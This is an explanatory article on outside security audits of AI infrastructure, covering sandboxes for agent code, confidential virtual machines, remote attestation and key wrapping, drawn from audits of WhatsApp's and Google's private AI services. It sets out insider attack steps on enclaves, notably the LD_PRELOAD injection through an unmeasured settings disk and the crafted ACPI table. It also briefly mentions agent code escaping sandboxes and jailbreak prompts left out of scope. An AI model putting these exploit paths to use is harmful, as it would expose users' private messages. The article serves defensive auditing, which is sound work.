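# Third-party security audits of isolation and key handling in AI infrastructure

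## What are isolation boundaries and key-handling controls?

In a third-party security audit, a company hires an outside firm to look for weaknesses in a system the company owns. When the system is AI infrastructure (the servers, chips and supporting software that run AI models), much of the work concerns two kinds of protection. An isolation boundary is a line that code or data should not be able to cross, together with whatever enforces it. A key-handling control restricts who may use a cryptographic key and for what purpose, such as decrypting a file, signing a software release or opening a connection.

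AI companies need isolation to contain the code that AI agents run and to keep their own staff from accessing users' private messages. An AI agent is a model that acts by running commands, and it executes code that no person has read. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists shell commands that the model writes, scripts that it fetches during a task and plugins of unknown origin. An AI assistant that summarises private messages often uses a model too large to run on a phone, so the messages have to be sent to the company's servers, where staff must not be able to access them.

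### From process limits to enclaves

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and the network. Ordinary programs reach these through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. The simplest sandbox (a restricted environment for untrusted code) is a set of process limits, rules under which the kernel refuses some of a program's calls or hides some files from it. Process limits add little overhead. Wang and Zheng's tool, for example, adds roughly 5 milliseconds to a program's start and needs no administrator rights. But the program shares the whole kernel with its host, the machine it runs on, and an exploitable bug in any permitted call can give the program control of the machine. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The security of process limits therefore depends on both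 the kernel and the people who write the rules.

A container packages a program with its own files and applies several limits to it. Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) describe the Linux version in *Firecracker*. Control groups cap processor and memory use, namespaces give the container its own list of processes, users and network interfaces, and a filter called seccomp-bpf blocks system calls. Agache and colleagues consider the filter the most important of these for security, but it is hard to configure because a tight filter breaks software that needs the blocked calls. A trivial program needs 15 different calls, and a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. The container also still shares the host's kernel. Amazon's engineers seem to have trusted this arrangement only partly. In the first version of Lambda, Amazon's service for running customers' short programs, they used containers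 to separate a single customer's programs but always gave different customers different virtual machines.

gVisor sits between the container and the virtual machine. It is a second kernel, which its developers wrote from scratch, and it runs as an ordinary program that answers the sandboxed code's system calls itself. An attacker has to break both gVisor and the host kernel behind it, and the two share no code. The price is compatibility, since code in the sandbox cannot use any Linux feature that the developers have not rewritten.

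A virtual machine has its own full kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical host and controls what hardware they see, separates this guest kernel from the physical machine with help from the processor. Code that compromises the guest kernel must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host. Guest and host still share the hardware, the hypervisor and, in common Linux set-ups, the parts of the host kernel that the hypervisor relies on. This shared code can be large. Agache and colleagues put QEMU, a popular program for running virtual machines, at more than 1.4 million lines, with another 120,000 in KVM, the Linux component beneath it. Firecracker, their replacement for QEMU, has about 50,000 lines. It starts a stripped-down "microVM" in under 125 milliseconds, while virtual machines typically take seconds, which helps explain why microVMs have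 caught on for AI agents. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, lists E2B and Vercel Sandbox among the commercial services that use them.

The ranking is only a rule of thumb. *SideKernel* treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open where to rank Apple's Seatbelt, a policy that the Mac's kernel enforces, because that depends on the threat model (the assumed attackers and their powers). Even in a strong sandbox, code can use whatever the configuration allows. For example, hostile code can use a database password left in the sandbox without having to escape.

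Unlike the boundaries described so far, which protect the host from the code, an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), protects the code and its data from the host. Phones contain small enclaves; *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects keys. Some server enclaves hold part of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX hold a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). A CVM keeps the hypervisor's boundary and adds encrypted memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never possess the encryption keys. On AMD hardware, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), a security processor inside the chip makes separate keys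 for each virtual machine and passes them directly to the memory controllers. Further checks stop a hostile hypervisor from swapping or replaying pages of memory, but the hypervisor can still refuse to run the virtual machine.

Since large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), the boundary must cover them too. Nvidia's recent GPUs can join a CVM over an encrypted link. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that this link adds less than 7% overhead when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answers requests, and almost none for one with 70 billion. Meta acknowledges that traffic between Nvidia's Hopper GPUs is unencrypted; the later Blackwell generation encrypts it.

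An enclave lets users avoid trusting the host's operating system, hypervisor and administrators, but they must still trust the chip's manufacturer, its firmware and the software inside the enclave. AMD also says that SEV-SNP does not defend against some side-channel attacks. In the best known of these, another workload on the same processor infers secrets from traces in a shared cache. Better engineering cannot yet remove the need for trust entirely. The security firm NCC Group audited Private AI Compute, Google's enclave-based AI service for phones, and Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that whoever designs the chip that runs the model could build a leak into it. Computing on data that stays encrypted throughout would prevent this, but the best known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI.

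### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a user check whether they are connected to an enclave and what is running in it. Without that check, encrypted memory is little help to the user. The procedure has four steps.

1. The host loads software into a new enclave. For a CVM this means the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up settings and a small initial file system.
2. The processor measures the software: it computes a cryptographic digest of what is in memory. The digest is short, and a change to a single byte of the software produces a different one.
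3. The chip signs the measurement, together with its firmware versions and settings. AMD's signing key derives from a secret inside that particular chip, combined with the firmware versions, and AMD's certificates vouch for it.
4. The other party checks the signature against the manufacturer's root key and compares the measurement with the value it expects. If the two differ, it sends nothing.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the standard vocabulary. The machine being checked is the attester, the party that judges its evidence is the verifier, and the party that acts on the judgement is the relying party. The expected values are called reference values, though engineers often call them "golden measurements". One machine can be both verifier and relying party. With WhatsApp's AI service, for example, the app on the phone does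 the checking itself. In Google's system, an internal service named Borg Prime checks the servers, and the phone relies on the result.

A signed report could still be a replay of an old one, or come from a different machine than the one the app is connected to. To detect replays, WhatsApp's app sends a fresh random number that the report must include. The enclave also adds a digest of the public key it is using for the connection, so the app can check that the report belongs to that connection.

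The first measurement covers only what the host loads at the start. Each stage then measures the next before starting it, a general pattern that Birkholz and colleagues describe as a cascade. In Meta's design, for example, the initial file system checks the main file system against a stored digest, and a program in the main file system then checks the application. The attestation report does not cover anything loaded outside this chain.

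A match establishes which software started and on what kind of chip. It doesn't establish whether the software is any good, which someone has to have checked by reading it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of even the narrower claim depends on the enclave technology, how current the list of expected values is, and trust in the manufacturer's attestation infrastructure.

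### Kinds of key, and wrapping

Encryption lets a company protect a lot of data by guarding a few short keys. Companies commonly keep the important keys in a key management service (KMS), which stores them and uses or releases them under access rules. The KMS may use a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that does the cryptographic work internally so that the key never has to leave it. An AI service typically depends on at least five kinds of key, and losing each kind does different damage.

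| Kind of key | What it does | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data encryption key (DEK) | Encrypts the data itself, such as stored chats or model weights | Read whatever data it covers |
| Connection key | Sets up an encrypted channel between two machines | Pose as one of them |
| Attestation key | Signs an enclave's measurement | Make any machine look like a genuine enclave |
| Software-signing key | Marks a release as approved | Pass off altered software as the real thing |
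| Access credential | Shows that a caller may use a service | Make requests in the owner's name |

*Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft revision of the US government's general guidance, classifies keys more finely, with separate entries, for example, for keys that protect data in transit and data at rest. Key lifetimes also vary widely. Meta's enclaves make a new connection key for each connection request, while the app carries AMD's root key in its code. A stolen connection key should therefore expose far less than a compromised root key.

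A DEK normally goes into storage only after another key has encrypted it. This is called wrapping. Suppose a company wants to store a 40-gigabyte file of model weights, M. Following the steps in Google Cloud's *Client-side encryption with Tink and Cloud KMS*, its server generates a random DEK, D, and encrypts the file with it:

C = Enc(D, M)

The server then sends D, which is only a few dozen bytes long, to the KMS. The KMS encrypts D under a key of its own, K, and returns the wrapped result:

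W = Enc(K, D)

The server stores C and W side by side and erases D. To read the weights later, it sends W to the KMS, which checks that the caller may use K and returns D. The server then uses D to decrypt the file. K never leaves the KMS, as Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* specifies, and the large file doesn't have to be sent there. A thief who copies the whole disk gets C and W but can't decrypt either. If the thief also gains permission to call the KMS, they can use it to unwrap W without stealing K, so the access rules deserve as much attention as the cryptography.

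### Why auditors examine the two together

Wrapping protects D in storage. But a machine must hold D unencrypted in memory to use the weights, and the KMS cannot control D once it is there. If a neighbouring program or an administrator can read that memory, they can get D no matter how carefully K was handled, so isolation is needed to protect D while it is in use.

A KMS can also make release of a key conditional on attestation. The enclave sends its signed report, and the KMS releases the key only if the measurement matches the approved value. Altered software has a different measurement, so it gets no key and cannot decrypt anything. Nobody can forget to make this check, because the service does not work without it. Birkholz and colleagues describe this arrangement for a manufacturer that wants to keep its AI model secret from the people who buy its devices. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design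 for running AI software in enclaves, likewise supplies secrets to an application only after its attestation succeeds. Google's Keystore holds the private key for users' requests and decrypts with it only for a server that has passed attestation.

An auditor who examines only the isolation boundary or only the key-handling controls could easily approve an insecure system. If the access rule in the KMS accepts any virtual machine in the company's account, an administrator can start an ordinary virtual machine, request the key and read it from memory, even if the enclave is flawless. If the rule is strict but the enclave loads a file that the measurement omits, an attacker can put code in that file, and the KMS, working as designed, will still release the key to the enclave.

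### Audits and their neighbours

In an audit, a company hires an outside firm and the two agree on what to examine. The firm then studies the design, and often the source code and configuration too. NCC Group's audit for Google took ten consultants a total of 100 person-days. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes an audit the firm did before the WhatsApp service launched.

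People often confuse audits with several other kinds of checks on the same systems. In a penetration test, which can form part of an audit, testers attack a system with its owner's permission to see how far they get. In a certification, an assessor compares an organisation or product with a published standard, and it receives a certificate if it conforms. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw, such as the rewards programme that Google plans to extend to Private AI Compute. Outside researchers also study systems uninvited. No company commissions their work or agrees its scope, so they choose their own targets and may publish attacks that the manufacturer had excluded from consideration.

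## How is an audit scoped and carried out?

Before the technical work starts, the commissioning company and the audit firm agree which parts of the system the firm will examine, which attackers it should assume, how much access it gets and how long it has. These decisions largely determine what the audit can find. Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp Private Processing, which runs AI features on users' messages, is a useful example because the firm published its plan of work along with its findings.

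### From the first call to the final report

Meta hired Trail of Bits to review the service's design, infrastructure and code while its own engineers were still building it. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, give these dates for the engagement:

| Date in 2025 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 24 and 28 January | Two calls to prepare the work |
| 3 to 28 February | Review by six consultants, with a status meeting every week |
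| 4 March | Draft report, and a meeting to go through it |
| 23 to 25 April | First fix review |
| 22 and 23 May | Second fix review |
| 13 June | First version of the full report |
| 26 August | Final report |

The February review took 12 engineer-weeks. Six consultants did the work over four calendar weeks, so they must have spent about half their time on it on average. The design review came first, took two engineer-weeks, and produced a map of the system and a list of attacks to consider. The infrastructure review took six engineer-weeks and covered the system as Meta had deployed it on its internal network. The code review ran in parallel and took the remaining four. It covered the programs that summarise chats, on the phone and on the server, and the software images of the confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

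Meta gave the auditors full access to source code and documentation, and to working hosts running confidential virtual machines (CVMs). Its engineers also answered questions in a shared chat. An outside attacker would have far less access, but the service is supposed to prevent Meta's own engineers from reading messages, and they have at least as much access as the auditors had.

In a fix review, the auditor checks whether the company has fixed the problems the audit found. Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days on this, equivalent to one person working on each of the five dates in April and May. That is enough time to check the fixes, but hardly enough to review everything else that had changed since February.

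The results therefore describe a system at one moment. NCC Group had the same problem when it audited the same service in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, reviewed the code as it stood when they began and warn that the version Meta launched may differ. Hess and colleagues recommend narrower follow-up reviews as the service matures, including one of the system that attests the GPUs once Meta has finished it. Google's Private AI Compute has been audited again since NCC Group's work in 2025. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025) lists a September 2026 audit, "Google Private AI Compute, Secure Server-Side Memory", as related work.

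### The questions

Trail of Bits set out to answer ten questions about WhatsApp's service, a list it describes as non-exhaustive. Some would suit almost any audit, such as whether Meta keeps third-party software up to date. Others are specific to this service, such as whether Meta's engineers could use their privileged access to defeat the service's privacy guarantees, whether anyone could change what the confidential virtual machines (CVMs) do without being detected by the app, Meta's partners or independent researchers, and whether Meta could route a chosen user to particular hardware.

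The question about routing matters because an insider who had broken into one enclave could then send a particular person's messages to it. To answer it, the auditors had to look beyond the enclaves. They examined how the app and Meta's systems use a relay that hides users' internet addresses from Meta and a service that issues anonymous tokens, which let Meta limit how often someone uses the system without knowing who they are.

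NCC Group organised its audit around seven assurances that Meta supplied, including that only the user can start a summary and that the service keeps no access to messages afterwards. An audit framed this way tests the assurances the company chose to give, so readers have to judge for themselves whether those assurances are enough.

### The threat model

Trail of Bits turned the questions into a threat model during the design review, using methods adapted from Mozilla and the US standards agency NIST. Its consultants read Meta's design documents, held a call with Meta's specialists and then worked through four steps.

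1. They listed the components of the system and the outside services it depends on.
2. They grouped the components into trust zones, which are clusters with a similar function and importance, and looked for the access controls between one zone and the next.
3. They listed the people who might attack the system and what each of them could already reach.
4. They wrote scenarios that match attackers to components, and sorted these into scenarios to examine and scenarios to leave out.

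A request starts on the phone and passes through a relay run by Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, which removes the user's IP address. Meta's gateway then forwards it to a confidential virtual machine (CVM) that coordinates the work. This CVM sends the messages to a second CVM, which summarizes them with a language model, and has a third check the summary. Cloudflare, another infrastructure company, signs entries in a transparency log, a public record of the software Meta has approved for these machines.

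Hess and colleagues list eight kinds of attacker. Meta's engineers and contractors are the most powerful because they can change the source code, control the build and release systems, administer the hosts and enter the data centres. Fastly's staff can watch traffic patterns and alter routing but cannot read the messages. Cloudflare's staff can sign a measurement they ought to reject. The other five are the chip makers, the app stores, outside firms that inspect Meta's private files under confidentiality agreements, ordinary users and external attackers.

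The auditors considered 15 scenarios in scope. In one, a group of Meta engineers builds and deploys a confidential virtual machine (CVM) image containing malicious code. In another, someone who controls the host gives the CVM a false time, which might make an expired certificate look valid. In a third, an attacker runs other programs on the same server as users' requests and collects timing information.

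They left out seven:

- An attacker gets different versions of the app to different users through the app stores.
- Someone at Fastly colludes with a Meta engineer to identify users.
- Someone at Cloudflare colludes with a Meta engineer to sign fraudulent log entries.
- A chip maker plants a flaw in its hardware or firmware.
- An attacker obtains AMD's or Nvidia's root signing key.
- An attacker uses specialised physical techniques on the processors in Meta's data centres.
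- A user tricks the model with a malicious prompt, either to get past its safety rules or to extract its hidden instructions.

Hess and colleagues explain that some attacks are out of scope because the service either makes no technical attempt to stop them or relies on protections outside the review. For example, collusion with Fastly is out of scope because Meta relies on a contract to prevent it, and the auditors did not examine the contract. An attack by a Cloudflare employee acting alone is in scope because the rest of the system is supposed to withstand it.

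A Meta engineer with persistent physical access to the servers is in scope. But the auditors excluded attacks in which that engineer disturbs a production chip, for example with a voltage glitch, or measures its physical emissions to recover a key, and they tested no physical attacks themselves. The exclusion covers only machines inside Meta's data centres. An attacker could still break a chip elsewhere and use its keys to impersonate one of Meta's servers, and the auditors reported a weakness of that kind. They also recommended tamper-evident protection for the servers.

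A threat model can reveal a problem before testing begins. *Confidential Space Security Assessment* (Pey, Gazdag and Costa, 2025) includes one for Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service that runs customers' programs on sensitive data in enclaves. NCC Group reviewed a version that uses Intel's TDX processors, with an Intel service to verify attestations and the customer's data stored at Amazon. The reviewers listed 13 assets worth attacking, 11 places to attack and eight existing controls, then checked which controls applied to each threat. They found no control for the threat that a customer could write an Amazon access rule loose enough to accept a debugging version of Confidential Space, which lets an operator log in. A tester who looked only for bugs in Google's code could easily miss this problem, because every program involved would be working as designed.

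Pey and colleagues also caution that a control in the model may not work properly in practice. Somebody still has to test it.

### What each method can reveal

An auditor can read design documents to find flaws that would remain even if the engineers followed the design exactly. For example, an auditor might notice that WhatsApp's app fetched one of its encryption keys from Meta, which could have identified a single user by giving them a unique key. Reading documents is also faster than reading code, but it cannot confirm that the engineers built what the documents describe.

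For *Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk*, Visinescu (2024) relied on documents alone. Hyperdisk is Google Cloud's disk storage service, and its confidential mode keeps the data encryption key (DEK) inside protected hardware. Google wanted NCC Group to check that the DEK never appears unencrypted in the infrastructure around that hardware, and that nobody can save or extract an unencrypted copy from inside it. Visinescu followed the key through each operation to see where it is unencrypted.

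When a customer creates a disk, a hardware security module (HSM) generates the data encryption key (DEK) and releases it only after encrypting it with the customer's key. To mount the disk, Google's software sends the encrypted DEK back to an HSM, while an enclave near the disk generates a temporary key pair. The key management service returns the DEK encrypted with the enclave's public key, so only that enclave can decrypt it. During reads and writes, the DEK stays in the enclave, which discards it when the session ends.

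Visinescu says that NCC Group "verified" both properties. That word is too strong because NCC Group did not have the source code. Its review supports the claim that a system built to Google's documents would have both properties. A programming error that wrote the DEK to a log file, for instance, would break the first property but would not appear in the documents.

In a configuration review, auditors read the settings that decide who may do what, such as access lists and kernel options. They can often compare these with a published standard, as Pey and colleagues did when they checked Confidential Space's Linux kernel against the recommendations of the Kernel Self-Protection Project. A feature can be switched on but have no effect. For example, AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts what programs may do, was active according to the settings and logs, but the folder for its rules was empty.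 The auditors confirmed this by looking inside a running machine.

In their audit of Private AI Compute, Anderson and colleagues reviewed the lists that control administrators' access and found the rules reasonable. However, they did not know Google's internal systems well enough to confirm that the rules were complete or that Google's servers enforced them.

Code review can uncover faults that rarely show up in normal use. Private AI Compute relies on a library that connects phones to servers, and one of its functions checks that each successful attestation belongs to the current connection. Anderson and colleagues noticed that if there are no successful attestations, the function has nothing to check and reports success. Ordinary testing would probably miss this because the situation should never occur, but a fault elsewhere in the program could cause it. They advised Google to make the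 function report a failure instead.

The main obstacle to code review is the amount of code. Anderson and colleagues describe code written in several programming languages that was hard to follow where one language called another. Auditors also often leave out the third-party code that programs depend on. Reviewers who have read the source code still need separate evidence that the servers run it.

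The most direct way to test an enclave is to act as a hostile host. Trail of Bits ran WhatsApp's CVM images on both genuine and modified hypervisors, and altered the data disks and initial file systems that the host supplies. If the design works, either the CVM rejects the altered input or its measurement changes and the phone refuses to connect. This test needs suitable hardware and the real images, so it depends heavily on the access the company grants. It covers only the alterations the auditors think of, and changing the host's software does not test the chip's resistance to physical attacks.

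Fuzzing makes an audit less dependent on the auditors' imagination. A program sends an interface huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Trail of Bits fuzzed the interfaces between host and enclave, where a single wrong length in a message might corrupt the enclave's memory. Fuzzing is much worse at finding mistakes that cause no crash. For example, an old attestation report is well formed, and an app that wrongly accepts it will keep running normally.

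Negative testing is better suited to catching that sort of mistake. The tester gives the system an input it should reject and checks that it does. An ordinary test confirms that the app can connect to a genuine server, so it passes even if the app checks nothing. A negative test presents the app with an old attestation report and passes only if the app refuses to connect. Trail of Bits concluded that such tests could have caught many of the 28 issues it found. A company's engineers can write these tests themselves and rerun them with every release, whereas an outside firm is there for only a few weeks.

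Auditors sometimes cannot run a test themselves and can only watch the company run it. When a program crashes, the operating system may save a copy of its memory, which could contain users' messages. Google said it had disabled this for Private AI Compute. NCC Group's consultants lacked the permissions to check, so Google's staff shared a screen, made three programs crash and showed that no copy appeared. The demonstration is useful evidence about those three programs, but the consultants had to trust Google's internal tools. They also could not confirm Google's claim that no other program handles raw user data.

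### How the scopes compare

The table describes five audits. A person-day is one person's work for a day, and dynamic testing means testing a system while it runs.

| Audit | Effort | Access | Main methods | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing (Hess and colleagues) | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days of fix review | Source code, documents, deployed hosts and CVMs | Design, configuration and code review; modified hosts; fuzzing | Physical tampering; Fastly's and Cloudflare's software; AMD and Nvidia firmware and drivers |
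| The same service (Bakos Lang and colleagues) | 115 person-days | Source code and development environments | Mainly code review, with some dynamic testing | Services and procedures of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD and Nvidia; code dependencies |
| Google Private AI Compute (Anderson and colleagues) | 100 person-days | Documents, selected code and configuration; a shared screen for the crash test | Architecture, code and configuration review | The AMD enclave platform; phone apps; the code of Google's internal encryption protocol |
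| Google Confidential Hyperdisk (Visinescu) | 10 person-days | Internal documents | Design review | Source code; the security of communication between components |
| Google Confidential Space (Pey and colleagues) | 34 person-days | Documents, launcher source code and a running system | Mainly dynamic testing, with code review, configuration review and threat modelling | Intel TDX itself |

Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks, which is 60 person-days at five days a week, or 65 with the fix review. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the same service, including retesting fixes, and used separate teams for cryptography, hardware and AI. Unlike Trail of Bits, it looked at Meta's choice of language model and the instructions given to it, and it reviewed the containers that Meta uses inside the CVMs. Trail of Bits commented on the plan for those containers but did not review their implementation.

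The total can overstate the time spent looking for faults. Of the 100 person-days on Private AI Compute, 21 went to the overall architecture, 20 to the connection library and attestation, 44 to five other components, and 15 to a public summary. Examination therefore took 85 person-days, and the five other components averaged about nine each. The smallest audit in the table was not necessarily the most hurried, since Visinescu had ten days for two properties of a single key.

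An audit may test a configuration that differs from the one customers use. This may have happened when three NCC Group consultants tested Confidential Space between 5 May and 2 June 2025. Their summary describes a production environment with some pre-production features switched on, but the data sheet in the same report labels it "Pre-production".

### How an exclusion limits the conclusion

Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has "robustly limited" the risk of exposing users' data, unless Google as a whole organisation decides to expose it. Much of that protection comes from enclaves. A user's request passes through a frontend server and a server that assigns it to an AI chip, and the answer returns through a server that filters it. All three servers run in enclaves, and the frontend's enclave uses AMD's SEV-SNP, according to Google's technical brief.

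NCC Group's scope excluded the AMD-based platform. The consultants could examine how the frontend checks an attestation, for example, but they had to assume that the host cannot read the enclave's memory and that the signed measurement is accurate. If the first assumption is wrong, a rogue administrator could read requests as they pass through the frontend, even with no flaws in the code that NCC Group reviewed. If the second is wrong, altered software could pass as the approved version.

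The audit therefore supports the conclusion that the reviewed components give users strong protection against a malicious insider, provided that the platform isolates and attests correctly. That is a substantial condition, because several of the most serious weaknesses in WhatsApp's service concerned what the CVM accepted from its host and how the app checked AMD's attestation. Google's platform may have no such faults, but this audit provides little evidence either way.

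Other reviews fill part of the gap. Visinescu mentions two reviews of AMD's firmware for its Milan processors. Google's Project Zero team published the results of one in May 2022, and NCC Group did the other in August 2023, taking 90 person-days. AMD addressed the issues the two teams found. These reviews are relevant to Private AI Compute only as far as its processors and firmware match the ones reviewed, and they cannot cover how Google sets up its platform, including which firmware versions it accepts and what it loads into each enclave.

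A smaller exclusion in the audit concerns ALTS, the protocol Google's internal servers use to encrypt their connections. NCC Group checked that the servers use ALTS correctly but did not review the code that implements it, so the audit could have missed a flaw there that could expose users' requests as they pass between enclaves.

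## How do hardware-protected enclaves fail?

The two audits of WhatsApp Private Processing examined how an enclave interacts with the machine that hosts it, which NCC Group's review of Google's service did not cover. The auditors found serious faults in that interaction without breaking AMD's memory encryption.

### The path of a message

When a user taps a button to request a summary, the app gathers the chosen messages, oldest first, and adds the senders' display names, the device's country setting and a random identifier. In the version that Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed, photos and videos stayed on the phone.

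The app encrypts the request in three layers. The outer layer protects the connection to Fastly's relay, the middle layer is for Meta's gateway, and only the orchestrator, the enclave that coordinates the work, can decrypt the inner one. Before the app sends any messages, it receives the orchestrator's attestation report by the same route and checks it.

| Stage | What it can read |
|---|---|
| Relay (Fastly) | The user's internet address, and the size and timing of requests |
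| Gateway (Meta) | The anonymous token that admits the request |
| Orchestrator enclave | The messages and the summary |
| Model enclave, with a GPU | The messages and the summary |
| Checking enclave, with a GPU | The summary |

The orchestrator opens encrypted connections to the other two enclaves after checking their attestations. The phone never contacts those enclaves, so it relies on the orchestrator's checks. At the time of NCC Group's audit, the summarising model was Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, running on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The checking enclave uses another model to decide whether the summary meets Meta's standards. The summary then returns to the phone by the same route, and the enclaves keep no copy.

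Each enclave is a confidential virtual machine (CVM) that QEMU starts on a host run by Meta's engineers. The host cannot read the CVM's encrypted memory, but it supplies its disks, describes its virtual hardware and carries all its traffic. As Bakos Lang and colleagues explain, the CVM leaves a few pages of its memory unencrypted so that it can exchange data with the outside. Anything that arrives this way could come from an attacker. According to Meta, each CVM serves several users, and a successful attack on one could expose all their messages.

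### Inputs that the measurement missed

A WhatsApp enclave needs some files from outside its software image, such as certificates and network settings. The host supplied them on a virtual disk, and the enclave copied a fixed list of them into its own file system at start-up. The measurement did not cover this disk. This was safe only as long as the files could only change harmless settings.

One of them could do much more (finding TOB-WAPI-13). It set the environment variables, named settings that a program receives when it starts, for a service that exports monitoring data. On Linux, a variable called LD_PRELOAD makes a program load an extra library of code. Hess and colleagues describe how a Meta engineer with access to the host could have exploited this:

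1. The engineer prepares a disk with a malicious program disguised as a data file, evil.json, and a settings file in which LD_PRELOAD points to it.
2. The enclave copies both. It accepts evil.json because the list of permitted files includes everything in one folder with a name ending in .json.
3. The monitoring service starts with administrator rights and loads the malicious program.
4. The program replaces the main service with a copy that sends users' messages out through the logs.

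The attestation would still have passed, because the measured software had not changed. Meta added the missing check on the contents of the settings file. According to Trail of Bits, the variables may now contain only letters, digits and a few symbols, and the enclave checks for dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD. The second check catches only the variables on its list. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to eventually stop passing outside data through environment variables.

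The copying step had a flaw too (TOB-WAPI-14). A script listed the files to copy with one name per line, but a Linux file name can contain a line break. The copying program would read such a name as two files and could put the second one outside the permitted folder. At the time, the second file could only land in the top-level folder, where it did no immediate harm, so the auditors rated the finding informational. With a slightly different list of permitted files, an attacker could have replaced the enclave's command shell. Meta has fixed this as well.

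The host also gives the enclave a standard set of tables, called ACPI tables, that describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs that the operating system runs to set up a device. The processor's launch measurement does not cover the tables, so a host could alter them without changing the measurement (TOB-WAPI-17). The enclave's kernel still ran the programs, as an ordinary computer would run those in its own manufacturer's tables.

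To demonstrate the problem, the auditors wrote a 176-byte table that declared an imaginary device. During start-up, the kernel ran the device's set-up program, which wrote a marker value to a memory address the auditors had chosen. Memory encryption did not prevent this because the enclave's own kernel wrote the value. An insider could have used the same method to read messages and keys or to run malicious code in the enclave.

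When AMD learned of the problem, it recommended a virtual trusted platform module, a protected component inside the virtual machine that can measure what the machine loads as it starts. Meta instead changed the bootloader, the program that starts the kernel. Trail of Bits reports that the new bootloader verifies signatures on the tables and that any tampering now changes the measurement. Meta mentions only "checks against ACPI table corruption" in the October 2026 version of its white paper and does not list the tables among the things the processor measures at launch. It is therefore unclear whether an altered table stops the enclave from starting or causes the phone to reject it, though either would protect the user.

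### Settings that escaped the check

An enclave can run the approved software and still be insecure if the processor runs it in the wrong mode. For instance, AMD's processors have a debugging mode that lets the host read the virtual machine's memory. A phone connecting to the enclave therefore needs to check the processor's settings as well as the software's measurement.

Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the attestation report lacked some configuration parameters (finding DKA). The phone could not check the missing parameters, so an insider might have weakened the configuration without failing attestation. They rated the risk as low, and Meta fixed the problem.

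The app also did not check some of the available settings (TOB-WAPI-9). AMD's attestation report includes a guest policy, which states the conditions under which the virtual machine may run. The app required debugging to be off, but Hess and colleagues list five other protections in the policy that it did not enforce. One stops the host from seeing encrypted memory, which can reveal patterns. Another disables a power meter whose readings can leak information about the processor's activity.

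These omissions would have made attacks on the hardware easier but did not expose messages directly, and the auditors rated the finding informational. Meta replied that its kernel did not yet support the missing protections and that it was working with its suppliers to add them. The 2026 white paper mentions required processor features without naming them, so readers cannot tell which of the five the app now enforces.

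### Devices that the host could attach

WhatsApp's enclaves are supposed to communicate only through virtual sockets, which are direct channels between a virtual machine and its host. But the enclave also set up any network interface the hypervisor provided (finding PWB), so an insider could have added one to give private data another way out. A network interface alone cannot read messages, so an attacker would also have needed a compromised or faulty program inside the enclave to send them. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the risk medium and named it among their three most notable findings. Meta fixed the flaw and states in its white paper that the enclave's operating system no longer has network interfaces.

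The hypervisor could also reach the enclave through I/O ports, numbered channels that a processor uses to exchange data with devices (TOB-WAPI-22). The orchestrator had ports open for a keyboard, a serial console and a QEMU device called fw_cfg, among others. The hypervisor can impersonate any virtual device and send responses designed to trigger a bug, so an enclave's device drivers can't safely trust the data they receive, as drivers on an ordinary computer usually can.

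The fw_cfg device was the most worrying because a host can use it to supply ACPI tables and other files. The auditors wrote a program that fetched their own file through the device's ports and wrote its contents to a chosen address in the enclave's memory. This was not a full attack, because they ran the program inside the enclave. A real attacker would have to modify the hypervisor and intercept the enclave's own use of the ports. If that worked, they could overwrite memory or exploit a bug to run code.

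Hess and colleagues recommended building the start-up settings and initial file system into the kernel so that the enclave would not need fw_cfg to load them. They also suggested a list of permitted ports, like the one in Intel's version of Linux for its TDX enclaves, which blocks the ports fw_cfg uses. They recorded the finding as resolved. The auditors checked the serial console too and found that Meta had correctly disabled automatic login in production.

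### The unverified GPU

The model enclave sends users' messages to its GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU can sign a report on its firmware and settings. In Meta's design, the model enclave and the checking enclave would collect these reports from their GPUs, and the orchestrator would verify them.

Trail of Bits found that the language-model servers did not verify the GPU's attestation (TOB-WAPI-28) and gave the finding its highest severity rating. In principle, an insider could have attached a GPU with altered firmware or weaker settings and read messages as the model processed them, even though the link to the GPU was encrypted. The phone's check would not have revealed this, because it covers only the orchestrator's software and processor.

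Hess and colleagues record this finding as resolved too. Meta now describes a check that takes place inside the CVM as it starts:

1. Meta fetches the expected measurements for the GPU's firmware and drivers from Nvidia in advance.
2. The host passes these values to the CVM.
3. The CVM obtains a signed report from the GPU, validates it and compares it with the expected values. It also accepts only certain firmware versions, which Meta has written into the checking code.
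4. If any check fails, the CVM shuts down.

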